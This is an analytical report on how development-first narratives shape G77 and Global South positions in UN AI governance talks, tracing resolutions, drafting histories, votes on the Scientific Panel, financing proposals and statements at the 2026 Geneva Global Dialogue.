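# How development-first narratives shape Global South positions on AI risk governance

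## Who negotiates, where, and what a development-first position is

The Group of 77 and China told the United Nations in July 2026 that artificial intelligence is "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group of 77 (G77) is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN. Uruguay's delegation delivered the Group of 77 (2026) statement in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America also start with development. Before they turn to the dangers, they ask who will have the technology, who will have the skills and money to use it, and who will write the rules.

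Hardly any delegate would deny that AI affects development, but it matters in a negotiation whether governments treat AI primarily as a hazard or as a development issue. If they treat it as a hazard, the talks resemble arms control, where governments argue over what to forbid and who may inspect. If they treat it as a development issue, the talks are more like those on trade or climate finance, where the argument is over who receives what, who pays, and how much freedom each government keeps. That shift also turns the countries with the most advanced AI companies from countries to restrain into countries that owe technology and funds.

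The development-first position is that AI governance should put access, skills, finance and national freedom of action ahead of limits on risk. This ranking also affects which proposals a poorer state can acceptably turn down. In Geneva the G77 endorsed safety, transparency and human oversight, and added that "concrete support" must accompany these principles so that all countries can carry them out. By that standard, a safety proposal without funding is incomplete, and a delegate can decline it without speaking against safety.

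### The parties and the terms

"Global South" here means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It is a political label, and the countries under it have no single policy. They include India, which wants to build its own advanced models, and countries where most people have never been online. The G77 was founded by 77 countries in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. China does not count itself as a member but speaks jointly with the group as "the Group of 77 and China". The group works by consensus, so its statements reflect what no member strongly objected to, which may differ from what any one member most wants. The African Union, a body of 55 African countries, takes its own positions, and most of its members also belong to the G77.

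Some writers prefer "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered economic marginalisation and where "communities have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". This definition includes race and history, whereas "developing country" refers only to income. The term also reflects the fact that most people live in these countries. Governments seldom use it in negotiations, so "Global South" is more practical for studying what they say there.

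Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier-risk agenda is the set of proposals to test, limit, slow or license these models because of severe dangers, chiefly misuse for weapons and the loss of human control. The scientific case for it now comes from well beyond a few Western laboratories. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, each named a representative to its advisory panel. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's own panel of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In its preliminary report, that panel warns that AI could let novices carry out attacks that once took expertise, in fields including biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that reliable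 methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, institutions, data and computing they need to develop, use and govern AI. A donor may use the term to mean a week of training for civil servants, while the government it is negotiating with may mean a national computing centre. The term can also cover safety work, and the Scientific Panel lists national and regional AI safety institutes among the ways to build capacity. So a request for capacity-building does not by itself mean that a government opposes managing risk, and much depends on which capacities it asks for.

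### What each forum can decide

Developing countries have reason to care where these talks take place, because their weight differs so much from one forum to another.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and G77 members hold more than two-thirds of the seats. The Assembly can adopt resolutions, create bodies and open treaty negotiations. It cannot compel a state to follow a resolution on AI, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

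The Security Council is the one body with the legal power to impose limits on AI that bind every UN member. It has debated AI, and in principle it could order states to restrict a use of AI that it considers a threat to peace. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and two of them are the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models. The Council therefore cannot impose limits on these two countries, where limits would matter most, unless they agree.

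The Assembly created the Global Dialogue, which the United Nations describes as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share lessons. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a Chatham House commentary, argues that the process could help countries align their technical standards and agree on shared safety baselines, but that it cannot put binding constraints on the United States or China. The Dialogue may also be short-lived. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an expert meeting held after Geneva pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

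The Assembly also created the Scientific Panel, which has a three-year remit. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. They can report that methods of control are lacking, but they do not say what governments should do about it. The co-chairs declined to make recommendations, saying that this would politicise the evidence.

Outside the UN, a series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The host country chooses the theme and the guests. The summits produce declarations that governments can choose whether to sign, and sometimes voluntary pledges from companies. BRICS, made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members, issues joint declarations by consensus. It has a development bank that can lend for infrastructure, but the group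 cannot make rules for its members. The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its leaders can give a proposal political weight and steer finance ministries towards it, but their declarations are not binding.

Most of the bargaining is therefore over wording, money, and which idea gets written down early enough to become the starting point for later law. How a government describes the problem matters more here than it would in tariff negotiations.

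### The AI divide in figures

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing, data, skills and power to shape AI. The broad definition matters because cheap subscriptions to foreign chatbots would close a gap in access but not the other gaps. The Scientific Panel likewise says that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

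Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is the part that researchers can best measure. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reported the same shares for May 2025. It estimated that its database covered only 10–20% of the world's total capacity in such clusters, though it thought the distribution was broadly representative. It has since retired the dataset.

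China's share varies considerably with the method of counting. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an estimate from customs records published in October 2026, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. The Chinese share is lower still when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which may be numerous. The remainder is not large by any method of counting, and it includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so Africa, Latin America and most of Asia have only a small part of it.

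Model production is similarly concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. By these numbers, the sharpest divide is between these two countries and everyone else. The Scientific Panel observes that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. China is a distant second in compute and a close competitor in models, yet it speaks in Geneva alongside countries that have almost none of either.

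The gap between rich and poor countries is plainer in basic internet access. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates that 2 billion people are offline in 2026. The figure widely used at the Geneva meetings, 2.2 billion, was an estimate for 2025 that the agency has since revised to 2.1 billion. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Fast 5G mobile networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the affordability threshold.

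The Scientific Panel cites a count by UN Trade and Development in which 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A delegate from a country without one may have no instructions on frontier models, in which case the language of the G77 is the obvious fallback.

### How a narrative could shape a position

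These figures show why the development-first account appeals to so many governments. It is harder to tell whether the account changes what they do in negotiations, but it could do so in at least three ways.

A development-first framing could determine what governments demand. A small country that imports all its AI might reasonably want cheaper computing, early warning when a new model makes cyberattacks easier, the right to test a foreign system before its hospitals adopt it, and compensation when that system fails. Computing and training look like development assistance, which ministries have long experience requesting. Early warning and testing rights would also serve the country's interests, but they look less like development assistance, and the country may never ask for them.

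The narrative could also make refusal easier by supplying respectable grounds for it. In Geneva, the G77 twice invoked "policy space", a term from trade talks for a government's freedom to choose its own economic policies without interference from international rules. A delegate who rejects a licensing scheme in the name of policy space does not have to address the evidence that some models are dangerous.

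A development-first position could also keep subjects off the agenda. This effect is the hardest to document, since a topic that nobody raises leaves no record in votes or speeches. There is a small hint of it in the Geneva statement, where the G77 welcomed the Scientific Panel's report as confirmation of what developing countries had long said about the concentration of AI, but did not mention the report's warnings about the control of autonomous systems. This is weak evidence, because the statement was a short consensus text, members could raise the matter in their own speeches, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes.

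### The rival explanation

A sceptic would say that interests drive these positions and the development narrative only justifies them afterwards. On this view, governments want money, technology and a forum where their votes count, and would want them whatever AI was like. They talk about "development" because it is the most respectable word for the claim. This explanation is simple, and it fits the fact that developing countries have asked for finance and technology transfer in negotiations on many other subjects.

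An explanation based on interests does less well on frontier risk, where the interests are unclear. A country with no frontier laboratory loses little if American and Chinese companies have to test their models more strictly. It might even gain, since it would import safer products from firms with a smaller lead. It loses if the same rules cut off its supply of chips or of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. It may lose later if it hopes to build a frontier model itself. A government weighing these effects could decide either for or against stricter rules, so a ready-made narrative can influence its decision most here.

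Finding the narrative and the position together does not prove that one shaped the other, because poverty and dependence could produce both. Better evidence would come from countries that share the narrative but have different interests. If a country that assembles chips, a Gulf state with many data centres and a country with neither all take the same position on frontier rules, the narrative is probably influencing them. Interests are the better explanation if their positions vary with what each has to gain or lose.

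*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in the AI supply chain with 117 policy documents, most of them national. Vietnam's own firms hold one recorded position, while its territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies. Across the sample, policies tend to mention visible end products, such as language models and capital investment, and omit the underlying materials, packaging and networking hardware. For some countries, the positions they hold hardly match the ones their policies mention. This counts somewhat against the view that policy simply follows from material interest. But ignorance could explain the mismatch as well as narrative could, and a national strategy is not the same as a negotiating position.

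Timing would also help show whether a position reflects interest. When a country acquires large data centres or a serious AI company of its own, its interests shift within a few years. If its position shifts too, that looks like interest, but if it keeps repeating the same phrases, habit or conviction seems more likely. Offers of money are another test. If funding persuades a government to accept a safety rule, its objection was probably about cost, but a government that turns down a well-funded offer because the rule came from the wrong forum has some other reason.

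The cleanest test of whether a narrative changes a country's position would keep a proposal's content the same and change only its description. For example, a diplomat could present a duty to report serious AI incidents as oversight of frontier models, or as protection for people who use mobile money in East Africa, where the Scientific Panel suggests that AI-powered scams might work through local payment platforms in local languages. If the second description wins support that the first did not, with the obligations and the money unchanged, then the narrative changed the position and interests did not. Real negotiations seldom hold everything else so constant. Narratives also shape interests. A finance ministry that has heard for years that AI is about catching up will count a delay in access as a loss, but may not count a reduction in risk as a gain.

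## What UN resolutions and votes show

A government has to work harder for a resolution than for a speech, because it must get other governments to accept each clause and usually gives something up in return. If a phrase survives months of this bargaining, some government thought it was worth defending. UN texts are therefore fairly good evidence of what developing countries want, but weaker evidence of what they oppose, since most objections are made in private.

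### How the General Assembly makes a text

A government can draft a General Assembly resolution itself and collect co-sponsors, as the United States and China each did with an AI resolution in 2024. Alternatively, the Assembly's President can appoint two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country, to draft the resolution on behalf of all member states. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The drafting took about eight months and is unusually well documented.

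The co-facilitators consulted governments in January and February 2025, heard outside groups, and circulated an "elements paper" on 28 February. In their covering letter, they wrote that the paper listed points on which they had seen "broad convergence" (United Nations, 2025). A group as large as the G77 has great influence at this stage, because nobody can report convergence on a point it rejects. A full "zero draft" followed on 19 March, then four revisions between mid-May and mid-July. Between drafts, delegates argue over single words and rely heavily on "agreed language", wording from earlier UN texts that is hard to refuse because everyone has already accepted it.

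The text then goes through a silence procedure, in which it stands unless someone objects by a deadline. The co-facilitators, Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated the fourth revision on 17 July and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day. One objection can reopen the text, so at this stage a single government has as much power as the whole G77. Someone probably did object, because the resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from the July draft in several places, but no objector has been publicly named.

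The last step is formal adoption. Most texts pass without a vote, but any member can ask for one. The G77 has enough members to win almost any vote it calls. On AI, its members seldom want to win that way, because they would be outvoting the countries that have the money and the AI models. The group gives up some of the wording it wants to keep those countries' support.

### Four texts in seventeen months

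Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI.

| Text | Who led the drafting | Safety | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law; manage risks over a system's whole life | Help for developing countries with skills and infrastructure | Encouragement to fund research, with no sum |
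| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors | Safe and trustworthy AI as a general aim | The main subject: training, joint research, technology transfer | No sum |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as co-facilitators | Risk-based governance, human oversight, a scientific panel | Open models, training data, affordable computing | Private and philanthropic investment; a request for financing options |
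| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as co-facilitators | Safe AI and human oversight, as topics for discussion | Capacity gaps, computing and open models, as topics for discussion | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |

The Assembly adopted all four resolutions without a vote, and none is binding. None contains the tools of the frontier-risk agenda, such as capability thresholds, licences or a duty to test a model before release. The development-first outlook does not explain this by itself, because the great powers had as much to do with the omission as the G77. The United States wrote the first text and did not include such limits. No draft of 79/325 from June 2025 onwards contained them either, so developing countries had none to strike out.

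The two 2024 resolutions show that co-sponsorship is weak evidence of a state's position. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have co-sponsored both. China co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Co-sponsoring doesn't commit a state to spend money or limit what it can do later, and a small mission can find it easier to sign than to explain a refusal.

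The difference in emphasis between the two texts still matters. The American text (78/265) linked safety and human rights to development, while the Chinese text (78/311), part of a wider programme of offers to developing countries, was about capacity. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) summarises the core of the Chinese text as a call for more cooperation on capacity-building that takes full account of developing countries' needs, policies and priorities. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, published that paper. In April 2026, the South Centre asked governments to use the Global Dialogue to carry out 78/311, but made no similar request about 78/265. Countries that signed both texts may care much more about one than the other. It is hard to trace what the sponsors gave up in drafting the two texts,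 because national sponsors normally circulate drafts among delegations without publishing them.

The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers far more than AI, lost language on finance between two public drafts. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), in a draft dated 26 June, would have had governments accept that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN usage, "means of implementation" covers money, technology and training, and "predictable" suggests funding that arrives every year regardless of donors' changing preferences. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the draft of 11 July, dropped that sentence from the paragraph but kept a general promise to provide the "required" means, including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which allow the owner of a technology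 to set a price or decline to share it. For AI, the drafters looked mainly to companies and philanthropists for new investment.

The Compact's adoption also shows that consensus can hide disagreement. Governments annexed it to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, and on the day of adoption Russia tried to add a clause against interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the Russian amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

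### What the G77 won and lost in resolution 79/325

The G77 opened with the digital divide when it set out its wishes in January 2025. In February it listed possible subjects for the Panel to study, with five under opportunities, two under governance, and one under risks ("Potential risks of emerging systems"). It called the list incomplete and did want the Panel to assess risk, but it had worked out its thinking on opportunities in much more detail.

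By its second revision, on 4 June, the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Global Dialogue, in a clause containing only those two words. The draft did not mention open-source AI. The G77 and China then announced that they could not support it, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks. The bloc wanted institutions that put support for developing countries first.

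The third revision of the United Nations draft came out on 24 June with much of what the group had asked for. The co-facilitators had expanded the two words into a full clause on bridging AI divides, getting access to AI applications and building skills in high-performance computing. They had also added open-source software and open AI models as a topic, "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel, and a paragraph on how UN agencies should help with capacity-building. The final text kept all of these additions in some form. The timing suggests that the group's refusal worked, although other delegations may have wanted the same things.

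The win was smaller than it looks, however, because the capacity clause repeats, almost word for word, a paragraph from the July 2024 draft of the Compact. The G77 had regained agreed language that nobody could easily oppose, and it applied only to topics for discussion, so no government took on a new obligation. The open-source clause in 79/325 is also looser than the Compact draft, where governments had promised to develop "safe and secure" open-source software and AI systems. The clause omits that qualifier, though safety is listed as a separate topic. The looser wording is more convenient for countries that depend on open-weight models.

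The Group of 77 did not get most of the institutional arrangements it wanted. It had wanted the Panel to work like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where a plenary of governments sits above the scientists. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), an update from a project that follows digital negotiations, describes a version of this idea in the May draft, a "Plenary on AI" of member states that would meet twice a year. By June the plenary had been dropped, leaving two question sessions a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs. In March the group had also asked for fellowships, quarterly digests, and a Dialogue held in one fixed location and separately from existing meetings. The resolution included none of these. The group did get a proposed selection committee removed, and it secured a promise that donations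 to the two bodies would be public.

The most revealing dispute was over what the Dialogue should produce. The May draft pointed towards a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt. The early June draft reduced this to a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. The late June draft proposed a separate resolution, and the July draft proposed a declaration that governments would negotiate. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the July draft and reports that the idea of a resolution had been contentious.

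The G77 wanted a stronger result. It had asked for policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks", and when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the group listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among the things it had pressed for. In this case, the group put development first and still wanted the UN to write more rules, with governments in charge of writing them. Those rules might have dealt more with access than with danger, but the weaker clause closed off an early route to a negotiated text on either.

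Governments regained some say over the Panel's membership in the last month before adoption. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restored a reference to member states nominating Panel members, which the July draft had dropped. It also restored a cap of two members per nationality. States appear to have accepted a weaker outcome from the Dialogue in exchange, but nothing public confirms this.

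On 26 August 2025 the Group of 77 told the General Assembly that it had shown "considerable flexibility", but that nobody should mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. This broadly matches the record, since the group accepted a resolution without a plenary of governments or a firm outcome but had been ready to reject one without a proper clause on capacity-building.

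### Who kept military AI out

Resolution 79/325 covers only civilian AI, a limit the drafters tightened during negotiations. The early June text recalled only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. By late June the drafters had applied the limit to the resolution itself, and by July to all work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital objected that this could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses.

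Nobody has publicly claimed the idea of excluding military AI from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, so we can only infer who wanted it. The military powers are the obvious candidates. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that states with strong militaries and advanced AI are cautious about new law on military AI or opposed to it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a committee of the Assembly approved two resolutions on military AI in November 2025 over the opposition of the United States and Russia. But the exclusion also suited the G77, which had insisted in March 2025 that the Panel and the Dialogue keep their focus on sustainable development. Debates about targeting software would leave less time to discuss computing centres. The exclusion was in any case agreed language by then, since both the American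 and the Chinese resolutions of 2024 had left out military uses.

Military AI has its own meetings. Governments held the first UN exchange devoted to it in Geneva in June 2026, but the United States and other countries did not attend, according to Klare (2026). Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, have been on the agenda of a separate arms control convention for more than a decade.

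Many developing countries take a different line in talks on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites a 2023 draft protocol on these weapons that would bind the states that joined it. Its fourteen sponsors all came from Latin America, Africa and Asia, and included Nigeria, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. So governments that emphasise development in civilian UN talks on AI have asked for binding limits on its military use. Anyone who reads only the civilian texts will underestimate how willing they are to restrain the technology. Their positions still reflect national interests, since India, which has a large military, had reservations about some of the wording on human control.

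### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. Unusually, it held a vote, which the United States had requested. The United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

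The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel only assesses evidence and has no power to do either. Paraguay gave no reason in the official summary. Its government is close to Washington, which may explain its vote, though this is speculation.

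Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, a Russian-nominated expert whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to a large state-owned bank. The summary includes no explanation from Tunisia or Paraguay.

The February vote was on whether to accept a list of names for the Panel, whose mandate the Assembly had settled the previous August, so it was not a vote on AI risk. It also did not split rich countries from poor ones. The European Union welcomed the Panel on behalf of its members and allies such as Canada, Australia and South Korea, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. The vote does show that the great majority of developing countries that took part were content to have a scientific body with AI risks in its remit. It is less clear whether they wanted the Panel for that reason, since it also offered them expertise that few could afford alone.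 China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

The vote also exposed two disagreements that earlier consensus had hidden. The first was between the United States and supporters of the UN process. The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but Bruun and colleagues note that within a month it rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council and skipped the launch. The second was within the Group of 77, which told the Assembly that it supported the list of names and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, broke with that position.

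### The money

The four texts refer to finance many times but include no figure for AI. In the July 2024 draft of the Compact, governments invited UN Secretary-General António Guterres to develop "innovative financing options" for AI capacity-building. His report changed the phrase to "innovative voluntary financing options". Adding "voluntary" rules out the predictable money that the June draft had mentioned, because voluntary donors can stop whenever they like. The G77 still welcomed the report in September 2025 and again in January 2026, when it added that global discussions on AI governance "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer".

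At the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of 3 billion dollars, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He described the target as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Divided equally among 130 countries, it would come to about 23 million dollars each, which could train many civil servants but would buy only a small computing centre.

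No pledge or payment to the fund is publicly known so far. Two months after the speech, South Centre, a think tank, was still proposing in its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue "mobilise resources" for the fund. The submission also warned that countries relying on voluntary help from outside partners risk becoming dependent on them without closing the gap.

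The new UN bodies are short of money too. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to pay for travel by delegates from developing countries. In April 2026, three months before the Geneva meeting, the Group of 77 was still stressing the need for that travel support.

The Assembly sets the UN's budget and divides the cost among all members, so the G77 formally had the votes to give both bodies regular funding. By custom, however, the Assembly decides budgets by consensus, and the largest contributor was the United States. The group accepted what it could get without a confrontation, as it had with the wording. No one has yet offered substantial funding in exchange for a safety commitment.

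## What governments say in speeches and submissions

A speech needs far less agreement than a resolution and commits the speaker to almost nothing, so it shows how a government wants others to see it but is a poor guide to what that government would fund or give up. Speeches by the G77 fall somewhere between a single government's speech and a resolution, because the whole group has to accept them.

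### The G77 statement in Geneva

The Group of 77 made four requests at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. It wanted capacity-building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation" and to go beyond training courses by strengthening universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations. It asked governments to put into practice the voluntary financing options that Guterres had set out. It wanted the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as host discussions. It also asked UN bodies to work together more closely, so that the Scientific Panel's evidence would lead to practical support.

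None of these requests is for a limit on a dangerous use of AI. The closest is the mention of regulators, since a country with a competent regulator can refuse an unsafe product.

The paragraph on safe and trustworthy AI comes near the end, right after one on sovereignty and policy space. In it, the group sets the condition that concrete support must accompany such principles. This is reasonable for duties that fall on developing countries themselves, since staffing a regulator or auditing a welfare system costs money. It has little bearing on duties that fall on frontier developers, because American or Chinese companies can test their models whether or not Uruguay receives a grant. Read literally, the condition does not apply to the main frontier-risk proposals, which the group neither accepted nor refused. A delegate could stretch it to argue that no safety rule should start until every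 country can help enforce it, but the group did not argue this in Geneva.

The group also said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". A Dialogue that produced a good agreement on testing but did not widen this access would fail by that standard.

### What changed between January 2025 and July 2026

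The G77 had spoken at many earlier UN meetings on the Panel and the Dialogue since January 2025. It repeatedly raised the technological gap between countries and usually wanted governments to stay in charge. Its statements about danger changed much more.

In January 2025 the Group of 77 said it wanted AI to be reliable, explainable and ethical, but its statement did not mention risk. By the launch of the Dialogue that September, the group was listing risk management among the subjects on which developing countries needed impartial scientific advice. In April 2026 it told the co-chairs that their plan for Geneva left out several subjects, including the energy and water that data centres use, the mining of critical minerals, the effect of AI on jobs, and the accountability of technology platforms. It also wanted to discuss "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that states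 impose without the Security Council's authority.

The Group of 77 made its strongest statement on risk on 8 May 2026, at a working session in New York on opportunities and AI divides. It spoke of "profound risks" and of the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and said, "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." This was a call for firmer rules, though the session's topic did not require the group to discuss regulation. In the same speech, it warned that measures restricting the flow of technology could widen the AI divide.

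These two points are largely compatible. Requiring companies to test their models would answer the complaint about voluntary approaches without restricting anyone's access, unless a model failed its test and its developer had to withhold it. Export controls on chips would restrict access without answering that complaint. The May statement therefore leaves room for mandatory testing, which is part of the frontier-risk agenda, but objects to export controls, which poorer countries often associate with that agenda.

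Neither point appeared in the Geneva speech two months later. The group also dropped surveillance, jobs and minerals, and reduced the environmental concern to the phrase "environmentally responsible". The two speeches are about the same length, so lack of room does not explain the omissions. The audience may be the reason. In May, diplomats were talking mostly to other diplomats about the agenda, while in July the group was addressing ministers, companies and possible donors. Disagreement among members could also explain the change, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

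The G77 also seems to have lowered its public demands on finance as the meeting came closer, much as it had done while negotiating resolution 79/325. In October 2025 it supported a Global Fund on AI for capacity-building, and in April 2026 it complained that the co-chairs' plan did not mention one. In May it asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible financial resources". By July it was asking only for the voluntary options and did not name the fund.

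The group did not mention the loss of human control over AI or its misuse for weapons in Geneva, or in eight of its earlier speeches from January 2025 to May 2026. The risks it raised were exclusion, bias, surveillance and the erosion of languages and cultures, which are mostly present harms. The Scientific Panel published its warnings about control only a week before Geneva, too late to have much effect on a text that so many governments had to clear. The speeches at the second Dialogue, in May 2027, will be a fairer test of whether the group takes up those warnings.

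### The missing words on human rights

The Geneva statement by the G77 and China contained no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law.

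Japan's place on the list shows that this was not a division between rich and poor countries. Uruguay's is more revealing, because its delegation also read out the G77 statement. At the same meeting, Uruguay invoked human rights law when it spoke for itself but not when it spoke for the group. A G77 speech can therefore leave out a member's own position, even that of the member delivering it.

The group's eight earlier speeches also leave out human rights. Yet the group's members let the American resolution of 2024 pass with human rights language in it, and many of them co-sponsored it. One possible reason for the omission is that human rights law restrains governments as well as companies, which is in tension with the group's emphasis on sovereignty. The Geneva statement did include respect for international law and safeguards against discrimination, which cover some of the same substance.

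G77 members often start from the group's position and then add their own. At a meeting with the Scientific Panel in June 2026, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with the statements of the G77 and the Arab League and added only a few points that they had not covered. The UAE is rich and has large ambitions in AI, so its interests differ greatly from those of most G77 members. Its endorsement is a sign that the development narrative can unite countries with different interests, but only a small one, since aligning with one's group is ordinary diplomatic courtesy.

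### The consultation before Geneva

The UN also asked governments and others for written views in the six months before the Dialogue, and received more than 1,500 submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of respondent to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

These answers look like direct evidence of a development-first outlook among governments, but the question limits what they can show. The UN asked respondents to tick up to four themes from resolution 79/325 that reflected "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity" (question reproduced in OECD, 2026), and they did not have to rank their choices. A theme probably came first because the most respondents ticked it, so a government that ticked both safety and capacity-building would have counted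 equally towards each, even if it cared much more about safety.

The words "by your entity" also matter because a ministry in a country without an AI company can improve skills and computing at home but can do very little about how a laboratory in California tests its models. It might sensibly tick capacity-building and still hope that someone else handles safety.

The ranking also does not distinguish South from North. The UN announced it on the opening day. According to the text carried by IT-Online, submissions came from all regional groups, but the text gives no totals for any theme, no number of government replies and no results by region. No fuller tabulation is public. "Governments" here could include Estonia and Japan as well as Bangladesh, and the other respondents included many from developing countries. One of these, a civil society coalition called the Global South Alliance (GSA,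 2026), asked for agreed red lines on AI as well as for finance. The number of governments that replied may also have been small. Even one submission from each of the 193 member states would have made up only about an eighth of the total.

The result is evidence of a gap between governments and other respondents. If the gap also exists within developing countries, a government's development-first position may not be the one its own universities and campaigners would choose. The UN could show whether it does by publishing the replies to this question by region and type of respondent.

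### What the co-chairs heard

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163 countries, which means 30 member states had no delegation, although Guterres described the meeting as 193 nations stepping through a door together. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

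*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), sets out four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence".

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
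- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

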